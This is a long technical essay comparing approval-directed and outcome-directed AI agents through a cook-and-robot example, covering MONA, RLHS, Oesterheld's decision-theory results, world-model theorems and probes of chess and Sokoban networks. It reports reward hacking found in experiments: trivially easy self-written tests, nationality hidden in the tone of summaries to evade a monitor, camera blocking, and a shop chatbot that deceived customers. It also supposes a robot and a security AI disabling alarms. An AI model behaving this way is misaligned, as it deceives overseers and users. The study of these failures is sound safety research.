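Suppose the cook's oven breaks a few days before a large dinner on Saturday. The robot can have it repaired, replace it, or wait to see whether the fault clears. A working oven on Saturday is worth 10 and a broken one 0. The cook has had this oven repaired before and thinks shops are slow to deliver, so she favours repair. The robot has learned that the manufacturer no longer makes the part needed for the repair and that a nearby shop has ovens in stock.

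| Action | Cook's chance of success | Cook's rating | Robot's chance of success | Robot's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 0.8 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Replace | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |

An approval-directed robot with accurate information about the cook's beliefs has the oven repaired, because she would rate that 8. An outcome-directed robot replaces it, because it forecasts that replacement is worth 7. Both robots have the same information about ovens, but each chooses only by its own score.

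Deferring to the cook loses 3 points if the robot's probabilities are right (4 instead of 7), and overruling her loses 3 points if hers are right (5 instead of 8). Which robot is better to own depends on whose forecasts deserve more trust, and an approval-directed robot follows the cook's.

Now let the cook learn some of what the robot knows. Suppose her probabilities move a fraction *w* of the way towards the robot's, so that *w* = 0 leaves her where she started and *w* = 1 brings her into full agreement. Her chance of success for repair becomes 0.8 − 0.4*w*, and her chance for replacement becomes 0.5 + 0.2*w*. Her ratings are then:

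repair: 8 − 4*w*

replace: 5 + 2*w*

wait: 3

The ratings for repair and replacement are equal when 8 − 4*w* = 5 + 2*w*, which gives *w* = 0.5 and a rating of 6 for each. The approval-directed robot repairs the oven when *w* is below 0.5 and replaces it when *w* is above 0.5. At *w* = 1 the cook's ratings are 4, 7 and 3, the same as the robot's own scores, but the two designs already choose the same action once *w* is above 0.5.

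The better informed the overseer is, the closer a forecast of its opinion comes to a forecast of the outcome. This is awkward for anyone who values approval direction both for its usefulness and for its difference from outcome direction, because the agent behaves least like an outcome-directed agent where the overseer is ignorant, which is also where it makes its worst mistakes.

Only the beliefs converge, though. The robots agree at *w* = 1 because the example has both use the cook's scale, on which a working oven is worth 10. A cook who disliked pressure cookers even after learning everything the robot knows about them would still rate them low.

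### Three ways to close the gap

Letting the overseer think for longer is one way to inform her. A cook with a few hours to spare might telephone the manufacturer. If the robot assigns a 50% chance to her calling, and expects the call to change her mind completely, it expects repair to get 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and replacement to get 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6, the same as at *w* = 0.5. To predict the rating of a cook who investigates, the robot has to predict what she would discover, which depends on the facts about ovens. Giving the overseer hours to think and assistants to help, as Christiano does for Hugh, therefore makes the robot's job much more like forecasting the outcome.

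Another way is to let the overseer ask the agent. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines the rating of an action as what Hugh would say if, instead of taking the action, Arthur asked him how good it was. While working out his answer, Hugh can consult Arthur. Christiano reasoned that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter again, until the limit is the available technology rather than the overseer's ability. In the oven example, the robot would tell the cook about the discontinued part and she would check. This works as long as the robot informs her and doesn't merely persuade her.

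The third way is for the cook to wait until Sunday, when she knows whether the oven worked, and give a rating of 10 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The robot expects a repair to get 0.4 × 10 = 4 and a replacement to get 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it replaces the oven. The cook doesn't need to learn about spare parts. With hindsight approval, the robot has to forecast how the outcome will look to the cook on Sunday, and her opinion on Wednesday is irrelevant.

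It isn't clear how far Christiano wanted to go in this direction. His 2014 essay allows for hindsight, but Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, infers from a later comment by Christiano that he considered it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action, without observing its consequences.

### Ngo's handicap and semi-myopia

Richard Ngo thought that giving up hindsight was a serious loss. In his 2020 argument against myopic training, he wrote that an overseer who rates actions before seeing their results must predict every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn to use. Such an overseer has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only needs to recognize a good result after it happens, and the agent works out which of its actions produced it.

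Ngo's main example was AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. Its designers could write a simple program to check who had won. Ngo thought that if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train AlphaGo to make it, development would have taken years or decades longer. Building a rocket raises the same difficulty. To approve of making particular nuts and bolts, the overseer would have to foresee that the rocket will need them, months before anyone fits them.

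Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the problem by letting the overseer wait. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good one. The overseer can give the email a reward of 0, then reward the agent later if a good reply arrives. Under myopic training, that later reward would not reinforce sending the email, so the overseer has to judge it immediately.

Ngo suggested a compromise he called semi-myopia, in which the overseer waits until a whole sequence of actions has played out and then gives each action its own approval score. This combines myopic training with hindsight approval, so the scores reflect what happened. Ngo thought it would recover part of what advance rating loses. The overseer would score a speech after the audience had reacted, and a business idea after someone had tried it.

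Rohin Shah had raised the same possibility in defence of myopic training, and Ngo replied that it undermines the reason for making the training myopic. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final situation is wonderful, an overseer who looks back over the whole series will give every action a high score. The agent then learns the series as it would from a single large reward at the end. In the oven example, a robot whose cook rates it on Sunday benefits from anything that makes the oven seem to be working on Sunday, including disconnecting the warning light. A cook who rated the disconnection on Wednesday, knowing what it was, would give it no credit.

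Ngo and Shah both acknowledged that waiting also has a practical limit. Nobody can wait a hundred years to rate one action, so an overseer has to rate plans that unfold over decades partly on a forecast.

### What MONA demands of the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues chose to accept the handicap. Their method, MONA, allows only foresight approval.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same scores for each step, and found that only ordinary training led to multi-step cheating. In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code. In another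 setting, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used only its summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the answer that scored as correct. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, while the MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality. In the third setting, a simple grid game, the ordinarily trained agent, unlike the MONA agent, learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

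The approval in these experiments was crude. The score for writing tests didn't measure whether they covered the whole problem, and the loan monitor checked only for mentions of nationality. In the grid game, the researchers started with ideal approval and added random errors to it. With larger errors, the agent had to count more steps of real reward to do the task well. Even with large errors, some number of steps gave strong performance without any cheating. An overseer's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, at least in tasks this small.

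The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn strategies whose merits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time but later proved brilliant. They think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, so they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and offered it as preparation for much more capable ones.

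Farquhar and colleagues also list six ways an overseer can form approval, ranging from pure forecasting to pure observation. The table follows their safety ranking, with the safest at the top.

| How the overseer forms approval | What it demands | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The ability to carry out the whole plan | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could follow up alone |
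| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The ability to judge a plan, which is usually easier than making one | The agent misses good actions whose point the overseer can't see |
| Hands the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Time, money and forecasters the overseer can trust | The forecasters may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
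| Finishes the task themselves, in a realistic simulator or in the real world | The simulator and the overseer's own time | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and rates the result | A simulator that the overseer can rely on | The agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward | No forecast at all | The method is the same as ordinary training |

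Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness without watching what the agent does next will often be the right choice. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

The prediction market best illustrates the question of whose forecast counts. Traders in a market on the loan task might notice that the summaries give away nationality. They would then correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would report their prediction as approval without learning the reason for it. The traders' forecast is better than the overseer's own, but the overseer no longer understands what they are approving. This is like *w* increasing in the oven example without the cook learning anything about ovens.

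Another experiment based approval on actual results instead of a forecast. The researchers kept the myopic training on the loan task, but a frozen model, one that no longer learned, read each summary and made the loan decision. The score for that decision served as the summary's approval. The cheating came back. The model that wrote the summaries learned to convey nationality through their tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone even though no one had trained the two to cooperate. In this task, then, it was safer for the agent to predict an opinion than an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

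### When the opinion is the problem

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied chatbots that advise customers, such as a shop assistant that answers questions about televisions. A customer who rates the conversation when it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Training on these ratings rewards a chatbot for making customers too optimistic.

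Liang and colleagues define two quantities that match the two objects of prediction. The foresight value of a conversation is the customer's expected utility according to the customer's own beliefs after it. The hindsight value is the customer's expected utility according to the AI's model of the world. In the notation used here, they replace

Σ Pᴴ(*o* | *s*, *a*) · Uᴴ(*o*) with Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) · Uᴴ(*o*).

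Hindsight value keeps the customer's scores but drops the customer's forecast, so it is what an outcome-directed agent would maximize if it adopted the customer's preferences.

Training uses simulated outcomes. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model predicts whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and an evaluator uses that prediction to rate the conversation. The prediction may be wrong, but if the language model's input leaves out what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the prediction.

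In the main setting, each customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Customers got a utility of 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase failed the requirement. If it met the requirement, their utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, with a maximum of 1. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,000 and $1,500, buying the cheaper one gave a utility of 1 and buying the other gave about 0.67.

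A chatbot trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one exchange, it told a customer that two of the products had 8K screens when none did. When customers gave their ratings after a simulated result instead, the average rating fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the result, so even a rough forecast that the chatbot couldn't influence was much better to train on than the opinion of a customer it could influence.

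They then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online, in ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants talked to the one trained on immediate ratings and half to the one trained on simulated hindsight. Each person rated the conversation from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
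| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate is based on buyers' choices to keep or return the product, and is unrelated to the regret formula in the delivery experiments. People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at the end of the conversation, and only their later results differed. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial satisfaction and how well they did.

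They also prove that longer hindsight makes feedback more accurate. If an evaluator sees the *N* steps that follow, the measured difference between two policies is within γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ) of the true difference. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, fifty steps of hindsight leave an error of at most 0.9⁵¹ / 0.1, or about 0.05. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees the rewards that matter to the customer, so it doesn't cover an agent that makes a bad result look good.

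In response to this work, Farquhar and colleagues describe the flattering shop assistant as a case of single-step cheating, since one misleading answer is enough, and MONA was never meant to prevent that. They would rather address it by giving overseers better help in judging answers. They would keep foresight approval because hindsight approval encourages multi-step cheating.

The two sets of results conflict less than this disagreement suggests. In the shop, the customer's opinion was unreliable, but the measure of the outcome was sound because the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had an 8K screen. In the loan task, the opinion was adequate, but the measure of the outcome was faulty because the researchers had made it reward the use of nationality. An agent should predict whichever of the two it is less able to corrupt. For a purchase that a customer can check within a week,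 that is probably the outcome. For a powerful agent working on a long project that few people understand, neither looks very safe, and the experiments are too small to show which would fail first.

### Overseers who learn from experience

Foresight and hindsight also become harder to separate once an overseer has been at work for a while. In a later discussion of his proposals, Christiano pointed out that an overseer sometimes expects an action to work because similar actions have worked before. He called this an important kind of reasoning that "you can't just leave out". If an overseer approved only of actions whose merits they understood, the agent could never take an action that works for obscure reasons, and it would lose out to less scrupulous agents.

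But an overseer who reasons this way lets past outcomes influence foresight approval. Christiano's example was an AI that protects a computer network and gets a high reward from its overseer whenever there seems to have been no attack. Suppose one of the AI's measures stops the network's alarm system from detecting attacks. The overseer sees no more alarms, concludes that the measure works, and from then on approves of it in advance. Christiano accepted that approval-directed agents can therefore have the dangers of hindsight even if their overseers never wait for a result. The other participant replied that people run the same risk when they decide for themselves, since anyone with a faulty detector will keep using whatever stops its alarms.

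Farquhar and colleagues' guarantee rests on a proof that treats approval as a fixed function of the present situation and action, so later events can't change it. An overseer who learns from results between projects doesn't fit that assumption, which limits what the guarantee covers. The agent still gains nothing within a single project by arranging good-looking results, but over many projects its approval predictor has to track what has seemed to work.

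### Whose decision theory governs the system

An agent and an overseer who agree on all the facts and want the same outcome can still disagree about what to do, because they may weigh the facts differently. Oesterheld studied this using Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice.

A player faces two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put the $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

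Under evidential decision theory, the player should choose the action that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it is full, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Under causal decision theory, the player should count only what the action causes. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. If the player thinks the closed box has a 50% chance of being full, the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking it alone and $501,000 for taking both.

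An evidential reasoner calculates E[U | *a*], the expected utility given that the action happens, while a causal reasoner calculates E[U | do(*a*)], the expected utility if something outside the situation forces the action.

Approval-directed agency can involve reasoning about both the outcome and the overseer's opinion of it. The overseer uses a decision theory to rate actions, and the agent uses its own to look for the action with the best rating. Oesterheld found that when the two theories differ, which one prevails depends on what the overseer looks at.

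Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent has won before giving the rating. The action then adds no further information, so the rating depends only on the payoff, and the overseer's decision theory has no effect. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking only the closed box, so it does that. A causal agent expects an extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so it takes both.

Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer rates taking only the closed box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer rates them at 500,000 and 501,000. The rating for each option is fixed before the agent acts, and the agent's choice directly causes the rating it receives. The agent therefore takes whichever option the overseer rates higher, whether it uses evidential or causal decision theory.

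Oesterheld proved both results for every combination of the two theories, using the law of total expectation, which also explains the diamond example. He assumed that the overseer knows at least as much as the agent, that there is only one decision to make, and that the overseer relies entirely on either the action or the state of the world. For cases where the overseer relies on both, he advised designers to make sure the agent and the overseer use the same decision theory.

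The result shows that under hindsight approval, the agent's own way of connecting actions to outcomes decides what it does, as it would in an outcome-directed agent. Under foresight approval, the overseer's view decides, whatever the agent believes about the closed box. Oesterheld concluded that designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer must have the overseer rate each action before observing anything new about the world. He added that the ratings would then be less accurate and the agent might learn more slowly.

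## Can approval be predicted accurately without a model of outcomes?

The kitchen robot could predict the cook's rating for soaking beans without working out what soaking leads to. It could rely on a surface cue, such as a packet of dried beans on the counter. It could find the earlier evening most like this one and reuse the rating she gave then. Or it could learn a function from situations and actions to scores, as the TAMER agents learned to do from their trainers' key presses.

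In his 2014 essay, Christiano described software he had written that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He pointed out that he could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. Such a model might predict the labels accurately without representing what either method would do.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call methods like these model-free. A model-based method predicts an action's outcome and computes a score from that prediction. Model-free scores can still reflect distant consequences, because they come from ratings that reflected those consequences. If model-free methods are accurate enough, step (3) of the objection fails, because the predictor gets the ratings right without predicting outcomes.

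### When the beans turn out to be lentils

Suppose the cook rates actions by their Q-values, 8 for soaking the beans and 1.8 for leaving them in the packet. After a few weeks the robot has a shortcut that gives these two numbers whenever it sees a packet on the counter, and they are always correct.

One evening the packet contains red lentils, which make a good dinner, worth 10, without soaking. Soaking them overnight turns them to mush, a dinner worth 3. The cook knows this, so she now rates soaking at −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and leaving them at 0.9 × 10 = 9.

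| | Soak | Leave in the packet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cook's rating for beans | 8 | 1.8 |
| Cook's rating for lentils | 1.7 | 9 |
| Shortcut's prediction for either | 8 | 1.8 |

The robot soaks the lentils. The link between the action and its result has changed, but the cook still wants the same things from a dinner. A model-based predictor stores that link separately from the value of each dinner, so it could learn about lentils from a cookbook, change one part of its model and get both ratings right, even though the cook had never rated anything to do with lentils. The shortcut, which doesn't model outcomes, can improve only with new ratings.

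A test on ordinary evenings would barely reveal this failure. The shortcut's two predictions for lentils are wrong by 6.3 and 7.2, an average of 6.75. If one evening in a hundred has lentils, its average error over all evenings is about 0.07, which looks almost perfect. Step (2), that an accurate predictor must track whatever the ratings depend on, is therefore false if "accurate" means a small average error in familiar conditions, but true if the predictor must also be right on the evening with lentils.

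The shortcut fails only if the cook knows what is in the packet. If she thinks it contains beans, the shortcut predicts her approval correctly, and a prediction based on the real dinner would be off by more than 6 for both actions.

### A network that predicts a chess engine's ratings

Chess is a better test of how far a learned shortcut can go than a kitchen, where a short list of rules can cover the situations, because chess has far too many positions to list. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built what is in effect an approval-directed agent with a chess engine, Stockfish 16, as its overseer. For each legal move in positions from 10 million games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds searching through possible continuations and rated the move by its estimated chance of winning. A neural network with 270 million parameters then learned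 to predict these 15.3 billion ratings. To play, the network predicts a rating for every legal move and the program picks the highest, without trying out any sequence of moves.

The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it wasn't just remembering cases. Its overseer still did better, solving 99.8% of the puzzles and earning a rating of 2711 in the researchers' own tournament, compared with 2299 for the network.

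One of the network's weaknesses came from the ratings, in which the researchers recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In a winning position, the network often gave several moves the top score. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had predicted scores above 99%.

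"Without search" describes only the program around the network. The network might do something like search internally, so it may still use a model of outcomes to predict ratings. Ruoss and colleagues raised the possibility of internal search when they compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters but different numbers of layers. A network with two layers solved about 55% of the test puzzles, and one with sixteen solved about 81%. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which search would need, but many other calculations would need them too.

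### How little a model has to contain

A predictor could also use a model that leaves out most of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can leave out without giving wrong values. Their definition uses the standard calculation for updating the value of a situation *s*:

new value of *s* = E[r(*s*, A) + γ · v(S′)]

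Here A is the action the agent's policy selects, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the situation that follows, and v is a way of scoring situations. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scorings if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every pair of a policy and a scoring from those sets.

Suppose soaked beans become chilli half the time and soup the other half, and the cook values each at 10. A model in which they always become chilli is wrong about half the dinners, but it still gives soaking the correct value of 8. Now suppose the cook also wants to know how many bowls she will have to wash. Chilli uses two and soup uses four, so the correct average is three, but the model gives two. Whether the model is equivalent to the truth therefore depends on what the cook wants to predict.

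Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow as policies and scorings are added. If the candidates include the true model, enough policies and scorings leave only that one. For example, a world with 20 situations and 5 actions has 19 × 20 × 5 = 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Under their formula, requiring a model to give correct values for ten independent scorings, whichever action the agent takes, leaves at most 1,000 free dimensions, and requiring it for twenty leaves none.

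They also prove that a model fitted to predict events as well as possible may get some values wrong even when another model of the same size would get them all right. A predictor with limited capacity may therefore do better by ignoring whatever doesn't affect the ratings. The general idea is now common in the field. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines a useful model as one that captures the properties relevant to its purpose, not every detail of reality.

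So even if an approval predictor does forecast consequences, the forecast can contain very little detail. A robot that serves one cook with one interest might represent tomorrow only as "a dinner worth 10". This is close to a shortcut, but the robot still represents an action's consequences separately from how much the cook values them, so it can cope with the lentils. It would need a fuller model to serve a more inquisitive cook, or several cooks who care about different things.

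### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the strongest mathematical support for step (3) in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a situation to reach immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

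The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many situations and at least two actions. The agent can get from any situation to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole situation and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time.

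Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its world. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the lid of a pressure cooker jams in 30% of uses. A robot has to press one of two buttons and then use the cooker 100 times. It succeeds with the left button if the lid jams *k* times or fewer, and with the right button otherwise. A competent robot presses right when *k* is 5 and left when *k* is 60. It switches when *k* is close to 30, so its choices reveal the 30% rate even if it has no component designed to represent lids. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in the inferred probability to about 0.07 for goals of depth 101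 and about 0.02 for depth 1,001.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random world of 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents violated the competence assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the situation and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also proved a version for agents that can handle a narrower range of goals.

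Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode the transition probabilities, which is the sense of "contain" in both titles. They state that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem.

A second theorem in the same paper covers myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. An optimal myopic agent's choices can't be used to infer useful bounds on any transition probability, because a choice between two actions shows at most which is likelier to meet the goal, not how likely either is to do so. Richens and colleagues conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model.

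### Does an approval predictor meet the assumptions?

An approval-directed agent seems at first to be myopic, because it tries only to predict the rating of its next action accurately and can treat that rating as arriving at the next step. The first theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, and a robot with one cook and one standing task has only one. Neither theorem shows that this robot needs a world model.

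But most overseers want different things on different days. Suppose the cook can ask for anything, including the odd bets about pressure cooker lids, and rates each action by how likely she thinks it is to get her what she asked for. A robot that always takes the action she would rate highest then counts as a goal-directed agent under the theorem, because her request is its goal and, in her judgment, it does nearly as well as possible at achieving it.

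Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to some model, rather than the real world, the same method recovers that model. The robot is nearly optimal by the cook's lights. Its choices follow her probabilities, Pᴴ, so the method would recover her beliefs about lids. If she thinks lids jam half the time, the robot switches buttons at about 50, regardless of what it has observed.

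An approval predictor also produces more than choices. Suppose the cook names some result *g* that she wants by the next step, and rates each action by her probability that it will bring *g* about:

Â(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Pᴴ(*g* | *s*, *a*)

A predictor that gets these ratings right to within 0.05 for every request, action and situation is an equally accurate model of what she thinks each action will lead to. This holds even though every request concerns only the next step. The exemption for myopic agents doesn't apply here, because it depends on seeing only which action ranks highest, and a predicted rating also gives the probability.

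This strongly supports step (3) for a predictor that has to anticipate an overseer with many different wishes. Such a predictor needs the information in the overseer's model of the world, in some form, but it doesn't need a better model than the overseer's or to run that model forward step by step. The information may also be stored outside the predictor. A robot that phones the cook before every action would pass the pressure cooker test just as well, but the cook would be the one with the beliefs about lids.

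### Reading future moves inside a network

The theorems leave open what happens inside a trained network, and researchers have studied this directly, mostly in networks that play games. The claim that a network represents outcomes can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a researcher can decode outcomes from the network's internal activity, that its output depends on them, or that it couldn't be accurate without them.

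The usual way to decode information from a neural network is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used probes on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with search, but they studied only the network that proposes moves and gave it one position at a time. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Their probe used the network's activity on the starting position to predict the move the player would make after the opponent's reply, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random settings, so the probe wasn't working out the moves by itself.

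Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves. Accuracy dropped for later moves, and for the seventh it was low but still better than with a random network.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box can easily get stuck for good, so the player has to think ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no world model in its design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's internal activity did far better than probes that read only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes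 from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent began with a short route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and built a longer one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar agent and found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Cruz could use probes to read the opponent's replies from Leela's activity, but interfering with the activity on the squares involved gave no clear evidence that those replies affected Leela's choice. The same doubt applies to language models. In a 2023 study cited by Jenner and colleagues, Pal and colleagues could partly decode words that a language model had yet to write, but they didn't focus on whether this information influenced the word the model was writing.

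### Changing the future moves and watching the choice

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network's output depends on this information by changing the information. They made a second version of each puzzle with one small difference, such as an extra piece, that changed the best move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity on a single square with its activity from the altered version. When they did this to the square where the player's next move after the first would land, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The same change to the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would turn 50% into about 37%.

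They also found a single connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Setting it to zero while leaving about 1.5 million others unchanged would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Cruz found that Leela considers more than one line of play. When he corrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, the network often switched to the alternative.

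Bush and colleagues could make their Sokoban agent follow a different plan by altering the one inside it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a similar network makes such plans. It stores future pushes in separate channels, one set for each direction. The connections between the channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition model. The network uses these connections to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. Training on rewards alone produced this partial world model and the procedure for planning with it, neither of which the designers had supplied.

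This is good evidence that a system that only has to output a good action may learn to forecast. It supports a weaker claim than step (3), though, because it shows that some networks forecast, not that every accurate predictor must.

### Forecasts that don't reach the answer

Leela's move-proposing network resembles an approval predictor because it is trained to predict another system's evaluation of each action. It learns from games in which a search program examines many continuations, and its training target is the share of the search devoted to each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied cases where the network predicts that evaluation incorrectly.

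They ran the network's final stage on the activity in its earlier layers to see what move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a losing or weaker one. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still lowered the odds of the correct move. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

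They also ran the search on these positions to see what the network should have predicted. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the winning move. The network therefore contained a correct forecast that influenced its output, but it still mispredicted the judgment it was trained to predict, because a tendency that works well in ordinary positions outweighed the forecast. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models, where late layers can override a correct answer after false examples in the prompt or because the model tends to agree with the user.

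An approval predictor could fail in the same way. It might represent that an unusual action would turn out well and that the overseer would see this, and still predict a low rating because unusual actions mostly get low ratings. Finding a forecast of outcomes inside the predictor therefore wouldn't be enough to tell us what rating it will predict.

### Could the network do without the forecast?

Nobody has shown that accurate chess ratings require look-ahead. When Jenner and colleagues damaged Leela's look-ahead, its answers to chess puzzles got worse, which shows that this network relies on look-ahead in those puzzles. Another network might reach the same accuracy by other means. Jenner and colleagues also picked the puzzles because a weaker network failed at them, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on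 a different square from the first move.

Another way to test this is to change the game and see which players get worse. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest one to copy Stockfish's best move. They then tested it on two variants that were not in its training data. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture everything instead of giving checkmate.

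| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal moves in tournament games | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players in the tournament | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Rating on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

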